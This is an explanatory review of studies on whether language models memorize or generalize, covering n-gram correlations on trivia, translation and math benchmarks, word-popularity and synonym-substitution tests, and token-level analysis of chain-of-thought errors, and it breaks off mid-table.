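*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures the ∞-gram version of distributional memorization on TriviaQA across checkpoints of five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It compares this correlation with changes in the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes from a text before predicting the next token.

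The study measures how many directions these representations use. If pᵢ is the share of their total variance that lies along direction i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

RankMe is 4 when the variance is spread equally over four directions, and about 1.2 when 97 percent lies along one direction and 1 percent along each of the others. RankMe fell at the beginning of training, then rose, then fell again. A simplified linear model went through the same three phases, but only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the representations had fewer dimensions than there were tokens in the vocabulary. It learned the frequent tokens first.

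Distributional memorization increased while RankMe was rising, peaked near the end of that phase, and then stayed level or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mainly after the peak. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. The study concludes that the models learn short word sequences first and only later become good at using longer contexts.

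The evidence for this explanation is limited, though the timing is interesting. The study describes its findings as primarily correlational. For each Pythia model, it reports a correlation of −0.64 to −0.89 between RankMe and SciQ accuracy across checkpoints, with p-values of 0.003 or less. But successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, just as several pairs from one question are not, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

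The ∞-gram model is also a poor guide to what a language model knows about trivia. In this study, 72 percent of the contexts it matched were four tokens or shorter, so it usually ignored most of the question. The correlation stayed level after its peak, which means that the language model's confidence had stopped becoming more like that of a predictor with a very short memory. This doesn't show whether the model's answers still followed the counts of names and facts elsewhere in the question. Wang and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, the task-gram correlation rose as models got larger, while the ∞-gram correlation fell.

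Trivia questions also leave little room for generalization in the ordinary sense, because a model cannot work out who sang "Feel Like Making Love" from general principles. It must have learned the name from some text, though a better grasp of long questions may help it retrieve the name. Much of the late improvement on TriviaQA therefore probably came from learning more facts, while the measure of memorization was flat or falling.

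## Factual questions, translation and mathematics compared

Wang and colleagues used these measures to compare four kinds of task. They tested Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters and counted phrases in the Pile. For mathematics, they also tested OLMo models and counted phrases in Dolma.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia questions, such as which European country first abolished capital punishment | exact match with an accepted answer |
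| WMT-09 | translation between English and other European languages | BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences with a human translation |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | share of correct choices |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | for Pythia, similarity to a reference solution; for OLMo, share of correct answers |

### Performance and the amount of matching text

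On all four tasks, large enough models did better where the corpus contained more of the task's phrase pairs. For TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues grouped the 10,000 test questions by how often their pairs occurred in the Pile and calculated the exact match rate for each group. For translation, they compared languages. Models with fewer than about 400 million parameters performed close to chance regardless of how much matching text there was. Performance jumped at about that size, with larger gains where there were more pairs.

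In a 2024 workshop version of the study, Wang and colleagues used this to explain emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. On their account, an ability requires both a large enough model and enough relevant text. But the scoring may cause some of the suddenness. If a three-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy on each token doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 improves eightfold on the whole answer, from 0.027 to 0.216.

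The counted text may not cause these patterns, since a language with many translated documents in the Pile probably has more untranslated text there too. The experiment in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoided this problem by adding examples of tasks unlikely to occur in ordinary training text to Dolma at chosen frequencies, then training OLMo models on the result. Models learned more features relevant to a task when its examples were more frequent, and larger models learned more of them than smaller ones. The paper also points out a problem that applies to phrase-pair counts: examples of a natural task take many surface forms, so their frequency is hard to measure.

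### The correlations for each task

Distributional memorization differed much more from task to task.

| Task | 3-gram pairs | 5-gram pairs | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.35 | below 0.25 | rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | above 0.25 | lower than for 3-grams | falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | lower than for knowledge subjects | higher than for 3-grams | falls |
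| WMT-09 | not significant | not significant | – |
| GSM8K | not significant | not significant | – |

Wang and colleagues give two incompatible figures for 5-gram pairs on TriviaQA, below 0.25 and then above 0.35. The second is probably a mistake, because it matches their figure for 3-gram pairs. On TriviaQA and MMLU, the ∞-gram correlation was never higher than the task-gram correlation, and it fell as models got larger.

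A correlation of 0.35 is modest. Its square is about 0.12, so the ranks of the corpus probabilities account for roughly 12 percent of the variation in the ranks of the model's probabilities. Noise in the table of pairs probably lowers the measured correlation, but even on trivia the counts leave most of the model's behavior unexplained.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models memorize more on simple tasks that require knowledge and generalize more on harder tasks that require reasoning. They place trivia in the first group, where performance appears to follow the corpus statistics of the answers, and translation and mathematics in the second, where it does not.

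The trend with model size on TriviaQA depends on the method. In the workshop version, the researchers added up the log counts of the pairs in each example and used a linear regression to predict the model's log probability from the sum. The share of variation the regression explained fell with model size on both trivia and translation, then rose slightly in the largest models. They concluded that small models memorize and large ones generalize. The final version uses conditional probabilities and rank correlation, and Wang and colleagues report that memorization increases with size only on factual questions. The newer method is better suited to values on different scales, but the trend needs support from other evidence because its direction changes with the statistic.

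### Trivia and other factual questions

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) provide such evidence for factual questions in *NanoKnow*, which studied nanochat, a family of small chat models trained on an open collection of educational web pages. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google and 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching training documents and searched them for the answer. Another language model then checked whether the text around each match answered the question.

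This last step removes coincidental matches that a plain co-occurrence count would include. For example, one Google question asks whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, and the expected answer is Rihanna, but the search found "Rihanna" in a passage about Icelandic musicians. The step reduced the share of Google questions with a matching document from 73.9 percent to 66.2 percent, so about one in ten questions with a match had only coincidental ones.

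Models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The gap was widest between questions with supporting documents and those with none. The main 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 19.6 percent of the supported Google questions and 0.8 percent of the unsupported ones. This gap overstates the effect of missing text because some of the unsupported questions are bad, such as one about who won "last year's" basketball championship. But it is still very large, and is more direct evidence than a correlation that the models needed to have seen the answer.

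The frequency effect disappeared in models with 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorize. However, even when given the relevant passage, they answered only 2 to 3 percent of the supported Google questions exactly, compared with about 50 percent for the larger models. They apparently couldn't answer questions in general, so their results are weak evidence about what they had stored.

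### Knowledge and reasoning within MMLU

Wang and colleagues sorted the MMLU subjects into 34 that mainly require knowledge, such as nutrition and world religions, and 22 that require calculation or logical reasoning, such as college mathematics. Formal logic is on neither list. Some choices are debatable, since high-school biology counts as reasoning while logical fallacies and microeconomics count as knowledge. Sorting whole subjects is also crude, because most exams mix definitions with problems.

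The two groups' correlations differ clearly only with 3-gram pairs and are similar with 5-gram pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions involve concepts that only longer phrases can express. This may be true, but the similarity threshold for 5-grams was so low that it removed almost no pairs, so comparing 3-grams with 5-grams partly compares a filtered table with an almost unfiltered one.

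An example from the slides by Wang and colleagues shows why matching short phrases works badly for some questions. A photon detector registers each photon with a probability of 0.1, and the question asks what happens when 100 photons arrive. All four answer options give an average of 10 detections and differ only in the standard deviation. The correct value is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Counting phrases about averages and deviations can show how common the topic is in the pretraining data, but not whether a model can calculate the standard deviation.

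The decline on the knowledge subjects is harder to explain, because these questions seem to require recall just as trivia does. Wang and colleagues note that MMLU covers more specialized and less common knowledge than TriviaQA. They suggest that larger models have to raise the probability of this rare knowledge above what the corpus statistics imply, which they call generalization.

Rarity alone can't explain a decline in rank correlation as models get larger. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the counts, so it would stay the same if every count were a hundred times smaller. Very low counts make that order less reliable, since a pair that occurs twice may outrank one that occurs once only by chance, but this weakens the correlation for models of every size.

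The second half of the explanation is more plausible. Small models may already know the common facts, so larger models improve mainly on the rare ones, which narrows the gap between common and rare facts and weakens the correlation. But this would mean that larger models need fewer examples to remember a fact. A model that has learned an obscure date from three web pages has memorized more, in the ordinary sense of the word. The falling correlation is compatible with better recall and is not evidence that the larger models reasoned their way to any answers.

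Another possible cause is that some MMLU pairs contain wrong answer options, including four of the five pairs published for one marketing question. If the correlation included such pairs, it would fall as models became better at rejecting those options.

### New phrase pairs in translation

For translation, Wang and colleagues counted new phrase pairs instead of relying on a correlation, and found that larger models produced more of them. They conclude that translation ability does not come from memorization and suggest that models transfer translation skills from one language to another.

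Merrill and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary text, where larger Pythia models copied more. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's prompts, which came from the Pile's validation set and might encourage copying because they resemble the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger models also copied more without a prompt. The earlier study also counted copied phrases, while Wang and colleagues counted pairs of phrases, and both phrases in a novel pair may be very common in the corpus. The Pile is mainly English, so many correct translations must count as novel pairs. A model that writes more fluent Spanish can therefore both copy more Spanish phrases and produce more novel pairs.

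Some published translations show how mistakes can add to the count. One test sentence concerns a law to limit "golden parachutes", large payments to departing executives. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model translated the phrase as "bonos de la parrilla", roughly "grill bonuses", in an otherwise good translation. The 410-million-parameter model wrote "champios de la empresa", but "champios" isn't a Spanish word. Both pairs are probably new, but neither is evidence of skill. A model can also raise the count by writing more, because the count is a total rather than a share.

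Controlled experiments led to different conclusions about translation. For *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model learned English and one of French, German or Spanish, and they varied only which bilingual documents stayed in the corpus.

| Documents in the training corpus | Average BLEU |
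|---|---|
| all | 22.3 |
| none with two languages | 9.8 |
| single-language documents, plus translated text | 20.2 |
| single-language documents, plus other mixtures of two related passages | 12.4 |

Documents with two languages made up about 2 percent of the corpus, and 14 percent of those contained translated text. These documents, which include bilingual dictionaries, thesis abstracts and Airbnb listings, were roughly 0.3 percent of the corpus but account for most of the difference in translation scores. Removing all the mixed-language documents changed scores on other cross-language tests much less, by about 10 percent for question answering and at most 4 percent for reasoning.

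Shao and colleagues found that removing mixed-language documents mainly damaged the matching of individual words. A model trained without them translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into German with "family" in place of "kids". This suggests that models learn word correspondences from translated text and combine them into sentences they have never seen. Such a model both memorizes and generalizes, which a single correlation can't show. The remaining score of 9.8 could partly reflect transfer between languages, though the filter may have missed some translated passages.

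The missing correlation in the study by Wang and colleagues is therefore probably due more to the counts than to translation itself. *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) found a relationship for single words, using models with 1.1 billion parameters trained mostly on English. At similar word frequencies, the models translated Chinese and Indonesian words correctly more often if the word and its translation had appeared within the same 2,048 tokens. This is only modest evidence because the models translated badly, with BLEU scores below 3.

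Document counts leave out information that affected translation scores in two other results from Qorib and colleagues. The model's English-to-Indonesian score was 22.0 when each sentence in the training data stood next to its translation, but 2.0 when the same English sentences were shuffled. A model whose translated text always put the English first scored 44.2 from English to Indonesian and 0.07 in the other direction. The number of documents containing both phrases could not have predicted this difference, because it is the same whichever phrase comes first.

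### Word problems that the models could not solve

The conclusion about mathematics has the least support in the experiment. Because Pythia models solved so few GSM8K problems, Wang and colleagues measured their performance with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the words of two texts. A wrong solution can still score well by this measure. For example, "The grocer has 418 − 173 = 255 apples left" differs by only one digit from the correct sentence, which has 245.

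With the prompts for which Wang and colleagues report accuracy, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model solved 2.6 to 2.8 percent of the GSM8K problems and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 2.7 to 2.8 percent. They attribute the improvement on GSM8K mainly to generalization, but accuracy barely differed between these two models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also solved few problems, between 2.5 and 3.1 percent. The correlation could therefore be missing in both families because the models solved so few problems.

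Much stronger models with published corpora are now available. Ettinger and colleagues report GSM8K scores of 67.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 75.5 percent for Olmo 3 at the same size. If the correlation were also absent in these models, poor performance on math problems could no longer explain its absence. To test this, the counts would have to include text from the later training stages.

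In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of weak models by choosing only types of calculation that their models got right at least 80 percent of the time. These were two-step arithmetic, finding slopes of lines and solving linear equations. They used Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers used gradients, rather than phrase counts, to estimate which of 5 million training documents had most influenced each response.

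The answer to a factual question appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. The answer to a calculation almost never appeared in those documents, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one calculation also tended to influence others of the same type, and many demonstrated the procedure in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues studied only 80 questions per model and a small sample of the training data, but their result is stronger evidence of a difference between facts and simple mathematics than the GSM8K correlations are, because their models could do the mathematics.

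A training experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers added mathematical exercises with solutions of at most ten steps to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model learned to solve some problems more complex than any in the exercises, including one that required 11 steps. One extra step is a modest extension, but the researchers could check this generalization against known training data.

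### Evidence from stronger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full four-task comparison on stronger models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* has the closest reuse of the measure, applying the ∞-gram version to TriviaQA and Pythia models again. Evidence from other methods supports the split, and this evidence is good for factual recall and fair for simple calculation. Translation does not clearly belong on either side.

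Some factual questions don't fit the division either. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines questions such as which of two countries has the larger area, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the models mostly relied on a frequency heuristic, choosing the name that occurs more often in text. A model using this heuristic would probably call France larger than Kazakhstan. The smaller models never learned the task reliably, so the researchers used the 32-billion-parameter model to test whether the same phases occur in nine kinds of comparison. In separate experiments with controlled training data, they traced the heuristic to the fact that some names occur far more often in text than others. The influence of corpus frequency on the answer to a factual question can thus depend on the stage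 of training as well as the kind of question.

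## Common-sense and grammar tests

Studies of factual questions count pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) asked the simpler question of whether models do better on a test item when its wording is common in their training data. They compared common-sense tests with grammar tests, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion.

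This division follows the distinction between formal and functional competence, which Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) base on neuroscience in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning and general knowledge. For example, people with aphasia, a language disorder, may have trouble with grammar but can still solve logic puzzles or compose music (*Large Language Models*, 2023).

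| Test | Competence | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | formal | prefer "this book" to "these book" |
| Subject-verb agreement | formal | prefer "the reports don't" to "the reports doesn't" |
| Anaphor agreement | formal | prefer "Raymond cited himself" to "Raymond cited herself" |
| Argument structure | formal | recognize, for example, which verbs can take an object |
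| LAMBADA | functional | supply the last word of a story passage |
| PIQA | functional | choose the physically sensible way to do something |
| COPA | functional | choose the likelier cause or effect of an event |
| WinoGrande | functional | choose which of two people or things fits a blank |

The grammar tests come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Every test except LAMBADA has two options, so guessing scores 50 percent.

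### The Instance Popularity Score

Ruzzetti and colleagues measure how common an item's wording is with the Instance Popularity Score (IPS). They split the item into 7-grams of tokens and use infini-gram's index to count each one in the model's pretraining corpus. They then sort the counts from the whole test into tenths and give each 7-gram a score from 1, for the rarest tenth, to 10. The IPS is the average:

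IPS(x) = (sum of the scores of the 7-grams in x) / (number of 7-grams in x).

Suppose a question offers two options, "keep milk cold by putting it in the fridge" and "keep milk cold by putting it in the oven". The counts in this example are invented, and each word is one token.

| 7-gram | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| keep milk cold by putting it in | 5 | 3 |
| milk cold by putting it in the | 9 | 4 |
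| cold by putting it in the fridge | 140 | 8 |
| cold by putting it in the oven | 1 | 2 |

The correct option has an IPS of (3 + 4 + 8)/3 = 5, and the wrong one has (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3. For tests with two options, Ruzzetti and colleagues divide the difference by the correct option's IPS, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. For LAMBADA, they use the IPS of the whole passage.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then divided each test at the median popularity. All four models tended to do better on the more popular half, by up to 20 points on PIQA, but popularity made little difference on the grammar tests. The researchers think WinoGrande behaved like the grammar tests because working out what a pronoun refers to is partly a matter of grammar.

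The weak effect on grammar may come from the score itself. A program generated the BLiMP sentences from templates, and a sentence such as "Sonia spins around Regina's podiatrist" contains few 7-grams, probably none of which occurs in any corpus. Ruzzetti and colleagues report average IPS values for items that a model got right in their original wording but wrong after a change of words. In the original wording, these averages were 1.1 to 2.7 on the grammar tests and 3.4 to 8.5 on LAMBADA, PIQA and COPA. If the other items are similar, splitting the grammar items at the median mostly compares rare wording with slightly rarer wording.

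The same applies to WinoGrande, where the averages were 1.7 to 2.7. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) explains that WinoGrande's creators also used an algorithm to reduce the biases that let a model solve items without common sense. If this removed items in which familiar wording gave away the answer, popularity would have little effect on the remaining items, whether or not they test grammar.

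### Replacing words with synonyms

In a second experiment, Ruzzetti and colleagues changed the wording while trying to keep the meaning. They replaced nouns and verbs, except names and auxiliary verbs, with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chose the WordNet definition that fit each word in its sentence. A program then picked a random synonym with that definition and matched the original word's plural or tense. "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault." The synonyms were generally rarer than the original words in both the Pile and Dolma.

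Accuracy fell on every test. The table gives the range across the four models; the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | Original accuracy | Loss, as share of original accuracy | Loss in points | Loss, as share of the margin above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 61–71% | 24–27% | 16–18 | 24–27% |
| PIQA | 74–79% | 16–18% | 12–15 | 50–53% |
| COPA | 79–85% | 20–28% | 16–22 | 55–73% |
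| WinoGrande | 60–69% | 7–10% | 4–7 | 36–56% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 94–96% | 12–13% | 12 | 26–28% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 87–90% | 14–16% | 13–14 | 34–36% |
| Argument structure | 81–82% | 13–15% | 10–12 | 33–38% |

Ruzzetti and colleagues measure results as a share of original accuracy and conclude that models rely too much on familiar wording, especially in functional tasks. For anaphor agreement, they report a loss of 7 to 9 percent, but the accuracies printed beside it imply a loss of 11 to 14 percent. They also list the score on the original anaphor test as about 75 percent in one table and about 99 percent in another, so the figures for this test are unreliable.

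Whether common-sense scores fell more than grammar scores depends on the measure. In percentage points, scores on PIQA and subject-verb agreement fell by about the same amount. The fairest measure is arguably the share of the margin above guessing that was lost, since a model that scores 50 percent on a two-option test is doing no better than chance. By this measure, PIQA and COPA scores still fell more than the grammar scores, but LAMBADA scores did not. The COPA scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test had only 100 questions, so those figures are rough.

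WinoGrande no longer looks much like a grammar test either. The three weaker models scored only 10 to 12 points above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. When Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande sentences to put the blank at the end, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model fell from 61 to 52 percent, close to guessing. They also had to change the scoring method, which may explain part of the drop, but the result is hard to reconcile with WinoGrande scores being robust to rewording.

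LAMBADA has a separate problem because the model has to predict the last word of the passage, which may also change. In the published example, the ending "the senior registration" became "the senior enrollment", so a model that follows the story and predicts "registration" gets no credit. Some of the loss on LAMBADA therefore probably comes from a less predictable answer rather than a failure to understand the passage.

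### Rare words or odd sentences

The experiment tests word frequency only if the synonyms change nothing else, but several of the published examples also change the register or meaning. "Collared" is slang, and "Vanessa did search that museum" does not mean quite the same as "Vanessa did explore that museum".

Automatic synonym replacement often picks words with the wrong meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements by an earlier program that also used WordNet, and found that only 20 percent matched the sense of the original word. That program ignored word senses, so the method of Ruzzetti and colleagues should do much better. But a replacement with the right sense can still sound unnatural. For the movie review "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee identify "commend" as the only valid replacement in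 WordNet, and few people would write "I highly commend it".

A synonym can also follow different grammatical rules. "She gave the museum a painting" is fine, but many speakers reject "She donated the museum a painting". In a test of argument structure, replacing a verb with a synonym could make the supposedly correct sentence ungrammatical.

To check whether the changes preserved meaning, Ruzzetti and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 50 examples from each subtask and asked whether the original and changed sentences meant the same. It answered "same" for 94.67 percent of them. This doesn't establish that the meaning was preserved, for three reasons. The researchers told the model to answer "same" even if there were unusual words, so the check could not detect odd sentences. A version of the same model had chosen the word senses, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The check apparently included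 no pairs with known differences in meaning, which would have shown whether the model could spot them.

That last gap matters because language models are lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which models used as judges accept most good answers but seldom reject bad ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which they caught fewer than 25 percent of bad answers. If Llama accepted every good replacement and caught a quarter of the bad ones, its 5.33 percent rejection rate would imply that about 21 percent of the replacements changed the meaning. The true rate for this task is unknown. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's error rates on examples labeled by people and correcting the result, which would be feasible here.

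Ruzzetti and colleagues also found that the IPS of newly failed items was lower after the replacement. But rarer words lower the IPS of almost any item, so this does not show that lower popularity caused the failures. A better comparison would be with the items the models still got right. Another good control would be to replace words with equally common synonyms. If accuracy fell nearly as much, rarity could not be the main cause.

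### Experiments that control word frequency

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) built new grammar tests instead of editing old ones. They generated each of BLiMP's 67 sentence types with common, rare and very rare words (those occurring less than about once in six million words). Seven models from four families gave much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on the very rare versions than on the common ones. This suggests that rarity explains little of the 10 to 14 points that the OLMo and Pythia models lost on grammar, and that unsuitable synonyms explain much of the rest. However, most of the seven models are newer than those models and some are far larger, so they may know more rare words.

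The average loss was small, but losses on some sentence types were large. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one test of passive sentences, which requires distinguishing verbs that can take an object, such as "readjust", from verbs that normally can't, such as "flounce". Accuracy on agreement tests, which depend mainly on visible word endings, was mostly stable.

People had trouble with the same sentences. Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs, including eight sentence types on which models got worse. For these types, the share of pairs they could not decide rose from 16 percent with common words to 33 percent with very rare ones, and their accuracy on the pairs they could decide fell from 98 to 88 percent. When White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two people chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on these types shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear sentences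 explain only part of the decline.

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with about 125 million parameters could tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. It counted how often words appeared in the models' actual training data, which contained only 10 or 100 million words. Accuracy was 29 to 32 points lower for the rarest words than for the most frequent ones when the error was in a word's meaning, but only 8 to 13 points lower when the error was in agreement.

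These results suggest an asymmetry: frequency seems to matter most when a task requires information about a particular word, because a model can learn that information only from text that uses the word. A model can learn a general rule such as subject-verb agreement from the many sentences that contain other words. This asymmetry does not match the distinction between formal and functional competence, because some knowledge about particular words is formal. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts word meaning as part of formal competence, and knowing which verbs take an object is also part of it.

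The best-controlled comparison for common sense found a much smaller effect than the synonym test. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite questions in both common and rare words, and kept only versions that three annotators all considered the same in meaning. With the rare wording, three large models scored about 2 points lower on common-sense questions and about 8 points lower on GSM8K word problems. A model may know a general procedure for arithmetic and still misread an unusually worded problem, so a lower score on rare wording does not by itself show that the model relied on memorized solutions.

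### Verbatim recall and membership scores

Ruzzetti and colleagues also used two kinds of score to test whether the models had simply memorized the test items. For the extraction scores, they gave a model the first half of an item and checked whether it completed the item word for word, and what probability it gave to the second half. The second kind comes from membership inference, which is used to estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. One membership score is the model's loss on an item, which is lower when the model gives the item a higher probability. The other compares that loss with the average loss on slightly reworded versions of the item.

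Ruzzetti and colleagues fed these scores to a simple classifier that predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The classifier did no better than always predicting that the model would be correct. They conclude that existing measures of memorization miss the models' dependence on familiar wording.

This analysis probably contains a mistake. When the researchers split the items by memorization score, the average accuracy of the two halves was the same for all four models, and it always matched the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. On LAMBADA, for example, the halves averaged about 71 percent for the smaller OLMo model, which scored 61 percent overall. The researchers seem to have compared every model's memorization scores with one model's answers. If so, the results for the other three models mean little.

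Even the results for the larger OLMo model are puzzling. On the grammar tests, a model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The losses on the two sentences should therefore predict correctness almost perfectly, but they predicted it only slightly better than chance.

Membership scores are also weak evidence about memorization in these models. They have trouble identifying training text, so they can't show that memorization is irrelevant to accuracy. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that membership inference methods have difficulty with Pythia models and the Pile. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in one set of tests with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, loss was barely better than guessing at identifying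 training text, except for code and mathematics.

The word-for-word completion score is more informative, although it was the same for every item and so could not predict anything. Presumably no model completed any item exactly. If so, the models did better on familiar wording without being able to recite the tests, which suggests a gap between verbatim recall and dependence on frequency. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) studies a similar gap in programming, where a model can reproduce the logic of a training example in code that looks quite different.

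## Step-by-step reasoning examined token by token

Counting the phrases in a test item gives one score for the whole item. That works for a one-word answer, but many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A model may recall one step and calculate the next, and a single score mixes the two.

One wrong token can also spoil every later step. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word problem about a hunter called Rick, who killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The total for both days is 25 + 12 + 36 = 73. For today's wolves, the model wrote 3 × 3 = 9 instead of 3 × 12 = 36. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, so explaining its final answer of 46 only requires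 explaining why it wrote "3" in place of "12".

### Three scores for each token

Li and colleagues developed STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization). It ranks the model's 20 most probable tokens at one position, first by probability and then by how often they occur with the surrounding text in a corpus. It then calculates Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It does this for three kinds of context.

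| Source | Context | Count for each candidate token |
|---|---|---|
| Local | the longest run of tokens just before the generated token that the token also follows in the corpus | how often the candidate follows that run |
| Mid-range | the shortest part of the answer so far that still leads the model to the same token without the question | how often the candidate co-occurs with the five most influential tokens in that part |
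| Long-range | the question | how often the candidate co-occurs with the five most influential tokens in the question |

STIM finds the influential tokens by altering the text and recording how much the probability of the generated token changes. The token's overall score is the highest of the three correlations, and the source of that correlation is called the dominant source.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appears in a list of ten items. The correct answer is six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. "Appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the corpus, and Li and colleagues conclude that such patterns, rather than actual counting, influenced the model. The table below shows how a local score is calculated, using invented numbers and five candidates instead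 of 20.

| Token after "appearing" | Model's probability | Rank | Count in corpus | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1 | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 600 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3 | 800 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 4 | 300 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 5 | 400 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The real example has another possible explanation. The model went through the list item by item before giving the total, and it then named five positions: 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10. It may have copied an item wrongly and then counted its faulty list correctly, in which case the familiar phrase did not cause the error.

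### Ordinary and rare problems

Li and colleagues tested the assistant version of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on four tasks, each in an ordinary form and a "long-tail" form meant to be rare in training text.

| Task | Ordinary version | Rare version | Accuracy with steps, ordinary → rare | Accuracy without steps, ordinary → rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied math | GSM8K word problems | larger numbers, decimals or binary | 82.0% → 25.6% | – |
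| Formulas | equations from GSM8K solutions | larger numbers, decimals or binary | 89.8% → 39.3% | 33.3% → 11.3% |
| Counting | short lists of common fruits | longer lists or rarer fruits | 43.1% → 19.2% | 40.5% → 21.4% |
| Capitalization | format a phrase as a book title | capitalize only the last word | 26.7% → 53.1% | 87.5% → 47.8% |

They read the drops as evidence that the model relies heavily on memorization, and say that writing out steps amplifies this. For formulas, the accuracy gap between the two versions grows from 22 to about 51 points when the model writes out its steps. But accuracy also starts much higher with steps, so the relative loss is smaller, at 56 percent compared with 66 percent without steps. On counting, both the absolute and relative losses are larger with steps.

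Most of the rare versions are also harder, which is a bigger problem. To get larger numbers, the researchers multiplied each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and added another such prime, so 220 + 23 − 80 became 2437 + 270 − 897. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in arithmetic generally falls as the numbers get longer. A list counts as rare if it has more than 20 items, even if they are ordinary items such as apples and pears.

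Some of the altered word problems probably make little sense. In one original problem, James buys 10 CDs at 40 percent off. The decimal version divides each number by 100, which would have him buy 0.1 CDs, and the version with larger numbers would raise the discount above 400 percent. A wrong answer to such a problem is poor evidence of memorization.

Capitalization is the only task whose rare version looks easier to do step by step, since it changes only one letter. When the model worked in steps, it was twice as accurate on the rare version as on the ordinary one. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can recall well-known titles directly, and that intermediate steps give it more chances to make mistakes. That may be true, but based on this result, difficulty also seems to matter at least as much as rarity.

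### Locating the wrong tokens

For each task and version, Li and colleagues sampled 200 wrong solutions and 200 correct ones. They used VersaPRM, a model trained to grade reasoning steps from 0 to 1, to find the first step in each wrong solution that scored below 0.9. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. The table gives the share of wrong tokens for which the local source was dominant, and the precision at one, or how often the token with the highest STIM score in a step was a wrong token.

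| Task | Local source dominant, ordinary | Local source dominant, rare | Precision at one | Precision of a random choice |
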